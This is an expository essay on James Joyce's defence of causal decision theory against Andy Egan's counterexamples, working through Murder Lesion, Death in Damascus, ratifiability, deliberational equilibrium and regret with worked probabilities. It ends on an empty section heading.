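# James Joyce's Defense of Causal Decision Theory in "Regret and Instability"

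## Egan's cases and the theory they challenge

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should do whatever she can expect to bring about the best results. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), she should do whatever she would be happiest to learn that she had done. CDT prevails among theorists who distinguish the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007, Andy Egan (2005) described cases in which CDT seems to recommend an act even though choosing it is strong evidence that it will turn out badly. James M. Joyce (2012) replied in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that these cases don't threaten CDT when it is applied properly. The dispute is about agents who, as they make up their minds,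 get new evidence about what their acts would cause.

### Two ways to value an act

Both theories rank acts by expected utility: the agent takes the value of each outcome an act might have, weights it by a probability, and adds up the results. They disagree about which probability to use. Call a way the world might be that the agent's act cannot influence a *state*. For CDT the value of an act A is

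U(A) = Σ prob(k) · u(A, k)

where the sum runs over the states k, prob(k) is the agent's present probability for k, and u(A, k) is the utility of the outcome that A would cause if k obtained. EDT changes one term:

V(A) = Σ prob(k | A) · u(A, k)

Here prob(k | A) is the probability of state k given that the agent does A. A causal decision theorist therefore evaluates every act with the same probabilities, while an evidential decision theorist evaluates each act with probabilities conditional on that act.

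EDT and CDT can disagree when an act is evidence of a state that it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, works out the values for an agent who is practically certain that the prediction is right. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Under CDT, if p is her probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. So CDT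 recommends taking both.

Egan sides with CDT on problems of this kind, which he illustrates with the Smoking Lesion. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because an underlying condition tends to cause both. EDT advises her not to smoke, since smoking would be a bad sign. But abstaining would not remove the condition, and she prefers smoking whether or not she gets cancer. David Lewis called the evidentialist approach an irrational policy of "managing the news", and Egan agrees. But he thinks that CDT fails too, and he admits that he has no third theory to replace it.

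### The Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

In the Psychopath Button, a case that Egan owes to David Braddon-Mitchell, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

Egan gives no utilities for this case, but Wedgwood assigns −90 to pressing if Paul is a psychopath, 10 to pressing if he is not, and 0 to not pressing. If p is Paul's probability that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of 10 − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 0.1. If p is 0.05, for example, pressing has a causal expected utility of 5, so it is better than not pressing according to CDT. Yet Paul should be nearly certain that if he presses, he is about to kill himself.

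Murder Lesion has the same structure. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10 because he would find out and react badly, and not shooting is worth 0. She has practised, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks that if she were to shoot she would very probably hit. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely both to attempt murder and to shake as they fire. Most people who shoot have this lesion, and most miss.

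If h is Mary's probability that she would hit if she shot, the causal expected utility of shooting is 10h − 10(1 − h), or 20h − 10, which beats 0 as long as h is above one half. Egan stipulates that h is above one half, but that it falls below one half on the assumption that Mary does shoot, since shooting would be a strong sign of the lesion. She can hold both opinions because she is "fairly confident" that she will not actually shoot, according to the published wording of the case, which Brad Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Her h is high largely because she expects not to shoot.

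### Joyce's version of Murder Lesion

Joyce rewrites the story with exact probabilities. Alfred is now a despot, and the agent has no moral qualms about killing him. She cares only about whether her fellow citizens end up better off. If she shoots and hits, life in the country improves (10). If she shoots and misses, Alfred makes it much worse (−30). If she refrains, nothing changes (0).

The agent is a random member of a population in which 20% have the lesion. The lesion makes people more likely to have the nerve to shoot, but it also makes their hands tremble. Of those who have it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those who lack it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. Whether the agent has the lesion therefore determines whether a shot would hit, so the agent needs to consider only two states, *lesion* and *no lesion*.

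Her starting probabilities are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 that she has the lesion and shoots, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that she has it and refrains, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 that she lacks it and shoots, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that she lacks it and refrains.

| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refrain | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column contains *act probabilities*, the agent's own estimates of how likely she is to perform each act. Isaac Levi rejected them, holding that an agent who is still deliberating about an act has no degree of belief that she will perform it. Joyce assumes that she can have one, and his reply to Egan depends on this assumption.

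With these figures CDT values shooting at

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = −6 + 8 = 2

and refraining at 0. More generally, U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × prob(lesion), so shooting comes out ahead exactly when the agent thinks the lesion less than 25% likely. She starts at 20%, not far below the line.

For EDT she needs the probability of the lesion given each act. Of the 0.24 that falls on shooting, 0.16 falls on shooting with the lesion, so prob(lesion | shoot) = 0.16/0.24 = 2/3. Likewise prob(lesion | refrain) = 0.04/0.76 = 1/19, or about 0.053. The evidential value of shooting is then

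V(shoot) = 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7

against 0 for refraining. In Murder Lesion, then, the evidential calculation gives the verdict that Egan wants. He cannot adopt it as his theory, because the same method tells Susan not to smoke.

### The argument against CDT

Joyce breaks Egan's argument into three claims: CDT recommends shooting as the only rational choice, most people have a strong intuition that refraining is the only rational choice, and that intuition is correct. If all three are true, CDT is false.

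The first claim seems to follow from the arithmetic, since 2 is more than 0. Egan supports it with a general description of CDT as telling the agent to do whatever has the best expected outcome, holding fixed her initial views about the causal structure of the world. Joyce rejects the claim because those initial views leave out evidence the agent could get without giving anything up.

The evidence for the second claim is informal. Egan reports his own reaction and the reactions of people he asked. He concedes in a footnote that some of them do not find shooting clearly irrational in Murder Lesion, but adds that "pretty much everyone" finds it irrational to press the button in Psychopath Button. Wedgwood agrees. One good counterexample is enough to refute a theory, so Egan can give up Murder Lesion if Psychopath Button succeeds. How much such reactions should count, if at all, is a separate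 question, and Joyce gives them little weight.

Egan bases the third claim on the principle that it is irrational, when choosing between two options, to pick "the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He allows exceptions for long shots with a large enough prize, and his payoffs are meant to rule those out. He also supports the principle with some stranger cases. In one, a time traveller wants to save a document that perished in the fire at the library of Alexandria. She has capable helpers and plenty of time, and if she has no firm view about what she will try, she may well think that an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed. Yet she knows that the fire happened, and so that any attempt she makes will fail. Egan thinks she should smuggle the document out instead. In another case, an infallible oracle has told someone to expect a bite from a rabid dog. Egan thinks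 this person should get vaccinated and put on thick clothes rather than poison the neighbours' dogs.

Whether Egan's principle condemns shooting depends on what "confidently expect" means. Before she decides, Joyce's agent thinks it 80% likely that a shot would hit, so she does not then expect shooting to cause the worse outcome. She expects that only on the assumption that she shoots, which raises her probability of missing to two thirds. The principle therefore condemns shooting only if the probability that assumes she shoots is the one that matters, but in the Smoking Lesion Egan refused to let a probability of that sort guide Susan's choice.

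Egan does have a reason for treating the two cases differently. Susan's condition affects her chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, and smoking is the better option for her with or without the condition, so learning that she probably has it gives her no reason to change her mind. In Murder Lesion, the lesion determines what shooting would do, so news about the lesion is news about the effects of the act. That news is hardly irrelevant under a theory that evaluates acts by their effects. Joyce accepts this point, which gives Egan's challenge its strength. He and Egan disagree about whether CDT, properly applied, already takes the news into account.

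### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

So far, the calculation that assumes the agent shoots has counted only against shooting. A similar calculation that assumes she refrains raises a problem for refraining too. Both problems can be stated using the idea of a *ratifiable* act, which Richard Jeffrey introduced into evidential decision theory and causal decision theorists later adapted. In Joyce's formulation, an act is causally ratifiable when it has at least as high a causal expected utility as any alternative, on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably decided on it. She imagines that she has made up her mind, updates her view of the states accordingly, and checks whether the act still does at least as well as the alternatives.

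In Murder Lesion, Joyce treats the decision to act and the act itself as equally good signs of the lesion.

| | Supposing she has decided to shoot | Supposing she has decided to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lesion | 2/3 | 1/19 |
| Value of shooting | −16.7 | 7.9 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable. If the agent has decided to shoot, she probably has the lesion and would miss, so refraining is better. If she has decided to refrain, she probably lacks it and would hit, so shooting is better. EDT also assigns −16.7 to shooting, but an evidential decision theorist compares it with the 0 for refraining in the right-hand column, where the agent has decided to refrain. She doesn't need the 7.9, which is the expected value of shooting for an agent who has decided to refrain.

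In the Psychopath Button, too, neither option passes the check. In Wedgwood's version, pressing is worth −90 if Paul has decided to press and 10 if he has decided not to, while not pressing is worth 0 either way. Wedgwood concludes that rational choice cannot require ratifiability, because that would leave Paul with no rational option, and it seems plain to Wedgwood that Paul should not press.

Causal decision theorists knew of problems with this structure long before Egan's paper. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed one in 1978, in an early defense of CDT, using a story that Armendt traces to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from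 an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in.

Suppose the man knows all this and values survival at 1 and death at 0. The value of going to Aleppo is then his probability that the book names Damascus. If he puts that at 0.6, Aleppo is the better choice, with a value of 0.6 against 0.4 for Damascus. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think that the book names Aleppo, and Damascus becomes the better choice. As he starts to favor Damascus, the same reasoning makes Aleppo look better again. A decision problem is *unstable* when, as here, leaning toward any act gives the agent evidence that another act is better.

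Joyce describes Murder Lesion as an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, and the asymmetry affects how people react. The man's two options in Death in Damascus mirror each other, so neither city looks like the obviously rational choice. In Egan's cases one option is safe, because refraining is worth 0 with or without the lesion and only shooting can lead to disaster. This readily explains why people would intuitively favor refraining. It is harder to see how the instability itself could justify that preference, since a decision to refrain undermines itself just as a decision to shoot does. Armendt presses this point against Egan.

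## How deliberation leads from the first calculation to indifference

Joyce agrees that shooting comes out ahead, 2 to 0, on the agent's initial beliefs, but he denies that she may act on that calculation yet.

### Evaluating an act and acting on the evaluation

Egan needs a principle that Joyce calls *Current Opinion Fixes Action* to move from the calculation to a conclusion about what the agent should do. It requires an agent, at every moment, to do whatever has the highest causal expected utility according to her beliefs at that moment. Joyce replaces this principle with two others. *Current Evaluation* requires her to evaluate her acts using her present beliefs, but leaves open whether she should act on the result. *Full Information* allows her to act on it only if those beliefs include all the evidence freely available to her and relevant to what her acts would cause.

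Joyce illustrates the difference with a game of Blackjack. A player has a seven face up and another card face down, which she can look at for free. She should stand if her cards total 17 or more, and take another card if they total 16 or less. Without looking, she puts her chance of having at least 17 at 0.4, so taking another card has the higher expected payoff. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to take another card before looking at her face-down card.

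In Murder Lesion, the evidence the agent has overlooked is the result of her own calculation. She initially thought she was only 24% likely to shoot. Now she finds that shooting looks best to her, which makes her more likely to shoot, and people who shoot tend to have the lesion. Her 20% credence that she has the lesion doesn't yet reflect this evidence.

The comparison with Blackjack isn't perfect. The player does not know the face-down card, whereas the value of shooting follows from probabilities and utilities that the agent already has, so an ideal reasoner would have worked it out at once. Joyce grants this in a footnote, but he thinks it doesn't help Egan. An ideal reasoner who considers herself free would never regard shooting as both the better act and the less likely one, so she could not hold the starting beliefs. Only a less than perfect agent can hold them, and she does have something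 to learn.

Joyce blames CDT's history for the common belief that it tells agents to act on their initial probabilities. Its founders developed it in response to Newcomb's problem, where the probabilities of the states don't affect what CDT recommends. Joyce illustrates this by changing one payoff in Murder Lesion, so that a miss leaves Alfred slightly chastened and is worth 1 instead of −30. Then U(shoot) = 10 − 9 × prob(lesion), which is above 0 however likely the lesion is. An agent who shoots straightaway in this version ignores some evidence, but that evidence could not have changed her decision, though it could with the original payoffs.

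### What the agent learns from her own preference

Two conditions describe how the agent responds to her evaluations. One, which concerns freedom, is that if she sees that an act has a higher causal expected utility than the alternative, she becomes more confident that she will do it, unless she is already certain. Joyce derives this from the agent's view of herself as someone who tries to do what is best and is free to do it.

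The other condition is that any preference she has between shooting and refraining is evidence about the lesion, and so changes her probability for it. Joyce doesn't say exactly how the lesion is connected with her choice. It might work through her desires or merely be correlated with free choices to shoot. His argument needs only her preference to be a sign of the lesion or of its absence.

If the evidence condition fails, CDT does recommend shooting. Joyce imagines a chance device in the agent's brain that switches to the lesion state 20% of the time at the moment of choice, whatever she prefers. Each time she learns that she prefers to shoot, she becomes more confident that she will, until she is certain. But she still thinks the lesion 20% likely, so the value of shooting stays at 2. Her choice is equivalent to one in which she knows that she has no lesion but that her gun misfires one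 time in five. Joyce thinks she should obviously shoot, since she has a four-in-five chance of 10 and a one-in-five chance of −30. Egan's challenge therefore needs the evidence condition, because without it shooting isn't the suicidal-looking choice that was meant to count against CDT.

Suppose the agent's beliefs already include all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. Then reflecting again on the value of shooting cannot change her probability for the lesion. By the evidence condition, this is possible only if shooting and refraining are equally good. Since U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × prob(lesion), her probability for the lesion must be exactly 0.25. At any other probability she would prefer one of the acts, and her preference would be evidence she had not yet used.

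Joyce needs the word *any* in the evidence condition, because his argument works only if even the faintest inclination counts as evidence about the lesion. If very slight preferences were not evidence, the agent's beliefs could settle a little below 0.25, where she slightly prefers shooting. By Joyce's own reasoning about the chance device, she should then shoot. Treating every inclination as evidence is reasonable for an idealized agent who knows exactly what each act is worth to her, but less obviously so for anyone else.

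### The run to equilibrium

The short argument shows where fully informed beliefs must lie. To explain how an agent might reach them, Joyce borrows a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The agent begins with probabilities for the states and for her own acts, and then repeats two steps. First she calculates the causal expected utility of each act from her current beliefs. Then she raises the probability of acts that are better than the *status quo* and lowers the probability of acts that are worse. The status quo is the average value of her acts, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to do each. Skyrms says that a rule of this kind "seeks the good". She has reached equilibrium when another round would change nothing.

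Joyce gives one such rule as an example. The new probability of an act is its old probability multiplied by the ratio of the act's utility to the status quo, on a scale that puts the worst possible outcome at zero. In Murder Lesion the worst outcome is −30, so every utility goes up by 30. If p is the probability of shooting and x is its value on the original scale, shooting is now worth x + 30 and refraining is worth 30. The status quo is p(x + 30) + 30(1 − p), or px + 30. The rule is therefore

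new p = p(x + 30) / (px + 30)

This gives the agent a new probability of shooting, but she also needs a new probability for the lesion. As an illustration, suppose that she holds fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion: 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she refrains. Then

prob(lesion) = 2/3 × p + 1/19 × (1 − p)

At the start p is 0.24 and x is 2, so the new p is 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252. That raises the probability of the lesion from 0.2 to about 0.207 and lowers the value of shooting to 1.71. Further rounds keep raising p and the probability of the lesion and lowering the value of shooting.

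| Round | Probability of shooting (p) | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.220 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 9/28 ≈ 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

An agent who starts more inclined to shoot approaches the same point from above. If p is 0.5, for example, shooting is worth about −4.4, and the rule lowers p to 0.46.

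At the limit, CDT permits her to shoot, refrain, or perform a mixed act, since these all have the same causal expected utility. By contrast, an evidential decision theorist with the same beliefs would refrain, because she evaluates each act as though she were certain to do it. Joyce thinks this is EDT's basic mistake. An agent cannot be certain both that she will shoot and that she will refrain, so at least one of the evaluations conflicts with what she believes about her own choice, even after she has learned all she can about the effects of her acts.

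An equilibrium of this kind exists only if 0.25 lies between prob(lesion | shoot) and prob(lesion | refrain). The agent's probability for the lesion is an average of the two, so it always lies between them. Suppose that the lesion made people only slightly more likely to shoot, so that 12% of those who have it shoot instead of 80%. Then prob(lesion | shoot) would be about 0.23. Even if the agent were certain of shooting, the probability of the lesion would be below 0.25, so shooting would remain the better option and p would rise to 1. That version doesn't help Egan, since EDT also recommends shooting in it. If both conditional probabilities were above 0.25, refraining would be better from the start under both theories. The cases that look like counterexamples are therefore those in which deliberation leaves the agent indifferent between shooting and refraining.

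### Whether Full Information belongs to causal decision theory

Armendt also thinks that Egan's cases fail to refute CDT, but he doesn't rely on Full Information. His *Simple Response* is that CDT gives correct advice at every moment of deliberation, relative to the agent's beliefs at that moment. CDT rightly recommends shooting given Mary's initial beliefs. Once she notices that she prefers to shoot, she comes to think that she probably has the lesion, and CDT then rightly recommends refraining. Egan's mistake is to hold CDT to its first recommendation after her beliefs have changed. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after this one revision of her beliefs, although another revision would favor shooting again and nothing in the case explains why she should stop there.

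On this view, Full Information is an "adornment" to CDT. It may be excellent advice about gathering evidence, but the theory works without it. Joyce replies that CDT has always required agents to rely on their best information about what their acts would cause, so a deliberational perspective is "already part of CDT". The formula for U(A) does not include this requirement, since it can be applied to whatever probabilities the agent has. But a theory of rational choice also needs a rule for when an agent may act on the result, and Current Opinion Fixes Action adds such a rule to the formula just as Full Information does.

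In the worked run, shooting is ahead in every round, so under Armendt's account an agent who stops after any number of rounds should shoot. Armendt therefore accepts Egan's claim about what CDT recommends for someone with the initial beliefs, but denies that the recommendation is irrational. He has a fair case, because even an agent who stops in round ten thinks it 76% likely that she would hit, and so doesn't confidently expect shooting to turn out worse. Joyce's defense is more ambitious, since he denies that CDT ever recommends only shooting in a case that could count against the theory.

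Moment-by-moment advice also has an awkward feature, which came up in an exchange between Schwarz and Dmitri Gallow. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz complains that nobody has ever defended a version of CDT that ties choice to the beliefs an agent had before deliberating. Gallow, citing Armendt, commented that there is a defended view on which an act is permissible at a time just when it maximizes utility at that time. On that view, Gallow pointed out, a man confident that he will go to Aleppo is not permitted to go there, and one confident that he will stay in Damascus is not permitted to stay. Schwarz replied that only permissibility at the time of choice matters in practice, and that this time comes at the end of deliberation. This brings the moment-by-moment view close to Joyce's whenever deliberation has time to finish.

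An agent often lacks the time to deliberate all the way to equilibrium. Armendt objects that deliberation uses up time and opportunities, and that it can be rational to act before reaching equilibrium. The worked run illustrates the problem, because the probability of the lesion gets ever closer to 0.25 but doesn't reach it in any finite number of rounds. Joyce has two possible replies. First, Full Information covers only evidence that is free, so it doesn't require anyone to keep deliberating when doing so uses up time or opportunities, and Armendt expects Joyce to agree. Second, the agent doesn't have to go through the rounds. In his slides for a talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes talk of deliberation as a crutch and says that equilibrium is what matters. An agent who sees where her reasoning is heading can solve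 10 − 40 × prob(lesion) = 0 directly. Armendt himself recommends a similar shortcut, which is to recognize the type of problem and just pick an act.

It is harder to say what an agent should do when deliberation takes time or effort. Armendt, drawing on Skyrms, suggests that she should seek more information when doing so has at least as much expected utility as acting now. In Blackjack, looking at the card easily passes this test, since the player might learn that she should stand. In Murder Lesion, the agent's starting beliefs don't justify further deliberation. On those beliefs, shooting now has an expected utility of 2, while deliberating to indifference and then tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of only 1. Joyce can reply that she should not trust an estimate that leaves out what she already knows about her own preference. But then she should keep deliberating because her beliefs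 are defective, not because she expects to gain by it. In this case, Full Information is a requirement on what she believes before she acts, which is also how Armendt describes it.

### How much depends on the dynamics

Joyce requires only that the update rule seek the good, not drop an act from consideration too abruptly, and treat every preference as evidence about the lesion. Deliberation under any such rule can settle only where prob(lesion) = 0.25. These requirements do not determine the probability of shooting at that point.

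The worked run held fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion. In his slides, Joyce calls this *free* updating, whereas *constrained* updating holds fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot. In the slides' version of the case, 30% of people have the lesion, 70% of those people shoot, 10% of the others shoot, and a miss has a utility of −10. Both methods end with a 50% probability of having the lesion, where the acts tie, but the probability of shooting is 0.60 under free updating and 0.40 under constrained updating. With the numbers from the 2012 paper, constrained updating gives a probability of shooting of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275, compared with 0.321 in the worked run.

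The two methods reflect different ideas of what it is to be free. A free updater thinks that if she is more inclined to shoot than most people, the statistics about people without the lesion may not apply to her. A constrained updater thinks they do apply, so that without the lesion she would still have only a 10% chance of shooting. In 2009 Joyce leaned toward constrained updating, though he had no principled argument against the alternative. The 2012 paper raises a difficulty for constrained updating. In the version where a miss is worth 1, shooting is better in both states, so a free agent should end up certain that she will shoot, but under constrained updating that probability never rises above 0.8.

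The same reasoning extends to other unstable problems. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Joyce's conditions to a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo lowers utility by 1. If q is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so the acts tie at q = 0.45 and the agent ends up slightly less likely to flee than to stay. Khan's main result concerns a proposal that an evidential decision theorist who reflects on her own beliefs and desires gradually stops treating her act as evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, she ends up taking both boxes whatever the details of that process, but in Death in Damascus the details can affect where she ends up, so deliberation alone does not guarantee a unique answer for every theory that uses it.

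CDT also has some trouble here. In Skyrms's model every decision problem has an equilibrium, but Schwarz points out that the proof assumes indecision is worth an average of the values of the acts the agent is undecided between. Suppose death is worth −10 and survival 0, and Death can foresee which city an undecided man will end up in. Then being undecided is worth −10 rather than the average of −5, so going straight to either city looks better. A similar problem arises in Murder Lesion if the lesion influences how the agent breaks the tie. At the end of the worked run, she would then have a 21% chance of shooting and missing and an 11% chance of shooting and hitting, so being undecided would be worth about −5.4 even though each act is worth 0. Joyce's equilibrium is safer if she breaks the tie by a method the lesion doesn't influence.

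How smoothly an agent reaches equilibrium also depends on the rule for revising beliefs. Armendt notes that in Death in Damascus, rules that seek the good and revise beliefs continuously are sure to converge, while rules that work in separate steps may overshoot and swing back and forth unless the steps shrink. With more than two acts, a stable equilibrium may not exist. A deliberative process can also be structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change in its rules can change its overall pattern, such as how many resting points it has. In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020) argue that in some decision problems this instability leaves certain qualitative features of rational deliberation under-determined, and they use the point against an argument that Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden made against CDT.

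Murder Lesion is more robust than that, at least under free updating. The value of shooting falls steadily as the probability of shooting rises, and it crosses zero once, at a probability of 9/28. Any rule that seeks the good therefore raises the probability of shooting when it is below 9/28 and lowers it when it is above. A slightly different payoff or a slightly weaker correlation would shift the crossing point but not eliminate it.

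## Whether it can be rational to choose an act one will regret

Once the agent in Murder Lesion is exactly 25% confident that she has the lesion, Joyce allows her to shoot, to refrain, or to toss a coin of any bias and shoot if it lands heads. Each option has a causal expected utility of 0, so she "can't go wrong". Some people will find this unacceptable because they think no plausible theory could permit shooting. Joyce discusses two reasons for thinking so: shooting seems irrational, and the agent knows she will regret it.

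### The intuition against shooting

Egan treats the common intuition against shooting as evidence that shooting is irrational. Joyce gives it little weight, because more than fifty years of psychological research have shown that people make systematic errors in evaluating acts, and that these errors often survive reflection. People persist with projects because of what they have already spent on them, and they sometimes reverse their preferences when only the description of the options changes. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a status quo, avoiding risk when they pursue gains and seeking it when they try to prevent losses.

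This attachment to the status quo could explain the reaction to Murder Lesion, where refraining keeps things as they are and shooting is a risky attempt to improve them. Joyce brings this out with a version in which life in the country is good, but the newly crowned Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people in celebration. Killing him preserves the good life (0), refraining lets the ten die (−10), and shooting and missing leads to both the ten deaths and a terrible regime (−40). Each utility is 10 lower than its counterpart in the original story, so the decision is the same. Yet Joyce says some people are not comfortable letting the ten die. He cites no survey for this, so his evidence is as informal as Egan's.

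Armendt prefers his own explanation, that people stop after one step of deliberation. He allows that framing and loss aversion may play a part, but points out that Egan emphasizes what Mary comes to expect, not how much she dreads the worst outcome.

Two of Joyce's variations help separate these explanations. In the retold story, one step of deliberation favors refraining just as it does in the original, so if the retelling weakens the intuition, Armendt's explanation is incomplete. In the variation with the chance device, the lesion is 20% likely whatever the agent prefers. The payoffs and the status quo are the same as in the original, but Joyce thinks she should obviously shoot. If most people agree with him, attachment to the status quo can't be the whole explanation either, and part of the resistance to shooting in the original case must come from the fact that shooting is a sign of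 the lesion.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that risk aversion can also explain the preference for a safe option in some unstable problems, with Psychopath Button as a test case. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory, which starts from an act's worst outcome and lets a cautious agent give less weight to her chance of doing better, for example by squaring that chance. In Murder Lesion, squaring gives shooting a value of −30 + 40 × prob(no lesion)², which is −4.4 on the agent's initial beliefs. A causal decision theorist with this attitude to risk would therefore prefer from the start to refrain.

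But refraining would not end up as her only rational choice. As she becomes more confident that she will refrain, the lesion looks less likely and shooting looks better. Under the earlier run's assumptions, shooting and refraining now tie when she thinks the lesion is about 13% likely, instead of 25%. Risk aversion can explain why people dislike shooting, but it doesn't remove the instability. Solomon takes no position on whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. If it isn't, a causal decision theorist can dismiss the intuition for that reason.

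### Two principles about regret

Joyce takes the objection from regret more seriously. Neither act is ratifiable, since deciding on either one makes the other look better. Even when her deliberation reaches equilibrium, as long as shooting is still any sign of the lesion, the lesion is more than 25% likely if she decides to shoot and less than 25% likely if she decides to refrain. So she knows she will regret whichever act she decides on. William Harper, Paul Weirich and J. H. Sobel hold that only ratifiable acts can be rational, which would rule out both acts.

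Their view draws support from the idea that it is foolish to choose something one knows one will regret when better informed. Joyce finds two principles in this idea. *No Regrets-I* forbids an act whenever the agent knows she will later have more evidence about its effects and will then think some alternative better. *No Regrets-II* forbids the act only if this knowledge makes an alternative better by her current estimate.

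Both principles give the right result for someone about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot pepper, for the first time. An expert warns her that she will deeply regret it. She learns something about the pepper from the warning, which immediately lowers the value she expects from eating it, so she should not eat it. In Murder Lesion, the agent's knowledge that she would regret shooting doesn't lower the value she expects from shooting, because she has already taken that knowledge into account. Shooting still ties for best. No Regrets-I nevertheless forbids her to shoot, while No Regrets-II does not. Joyce accepts only No Regrets-II, which he expects every causal decision theorist to endorse.

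Joyce can also appeal to a principle that his opponents use. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that the value an agent now places on an act should equal the value she expects to place on it after learning more. If a friend who shares your beliefs and values then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, but can advise you how to act, you should take his advice. Arntzenius thinks you should trust your better-informed future self in the same way. But in Murder Lesion, the agent's future self will favor refraining if she decides to shoot, and shooting if she decides to refrain. Since she doesn't know which of these future selves she will become, the principle implies that she should average their evaluations.

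### How expected utility already counts regret

This average is the causal expected utility she already has. In the equilibrium worked out earlier, her probability of deciding to shoot is 9/28. Shooting is worth −16.67 if she decides to shoot and 7.89 if she decides to refrain, so its overall value is

9/28 × (−16.67) + 19/28 × 7.89 = −5.36 + 5.36 = 0

Refraining is worth 0 whatever she decides, so the value of shooting already includes the regret that would follow a decision to shoot, weighted by how likely that decision is. Joyce says that lowering the value of shooting again because it is unratifiable would be double counting.

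Joyce applies the same reasoning to a mixed act that leads to shooting with a probability of 9/28. If choosing it is no evidence about the lesion, the agent's probability of having the lesion stays at 25% after she chooses it. She then has no reason to change her mind, so the mixed act is ratifiable. But it is also worth 0, so she has no more reason to choose it than to shoot or refrain.

Joyce adds that she can't be sure her regret will be *warranted*, meaning that it would still be appropriate if she knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. At equilibrium she thinks it 25% likely that she has the lesion, which would warrant regret about shooting, and 75% likely that she lacks it, which would warrant regret about refraining. A 25% chance of losing 30 balances a 75% chance of forgoing 10, since each comes to 7.5.

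The percentages change if she takes her decision into account. Her regret is 2/3 likely to be warranted given that she shoots, and 18/19 likely given that she refrains. Overall, she should be about 86% confident that she will have warranted regret about her choice. Joyce says that she should not strongly believe "If I decide to shoot my subsequent regrets will be warranted", or the matching claim about refraining. He is right about what each act would cause, given her present beliefs, but not about what she should expect on learning that she has decided on it. CDT weighs acts by the first kind of probability, so Joyce is entitled to his figures of 25% and 75%. But he won't persuade anyone who doubts that these are the right probabilities to use.

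An opponent might also object that the agent would reverse either decision if she could. Joyce replies that if she can, she is still deliberating and will return to equilibrium. If she can't, she has to rely on the information she has before the choice, which leaves the acts tied.

A case by Anil Gupta, which Egan discusses, shows that a ratifiable act can be a bad choice. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette, or not smoke. People inclined to smoke one of the two would do slightly better smoking the other and much worse not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would do slightly worse if they smoked either, so not smoking is the only ratifiable option.

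Some invented utilities make the problem easier to see.

| | Inclined to cigars | Inclined to cigarettes | Inclined not to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke a cigar | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Smoke a cigarette | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Don't smoke | −50 | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has a strong urge to smoke and gives a probability of 0.48 to each of the two inclinations to smoke and 0.04 to the inclination not to. Smoking either product has an expected utility of about 9.1, and not smoking has one of −48. Joyce thinks it would "clearly be crazy" for her not to smoke merely because that choice is ratifiable. But if she were 99% sure that she was inclined not to smoke, not smoking would be best. Expected utility depends on how likely each regret is and how much is at stake, and a simple test of ratifiability includes neither.

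### Arntzenius's theory and Plommer's criticism

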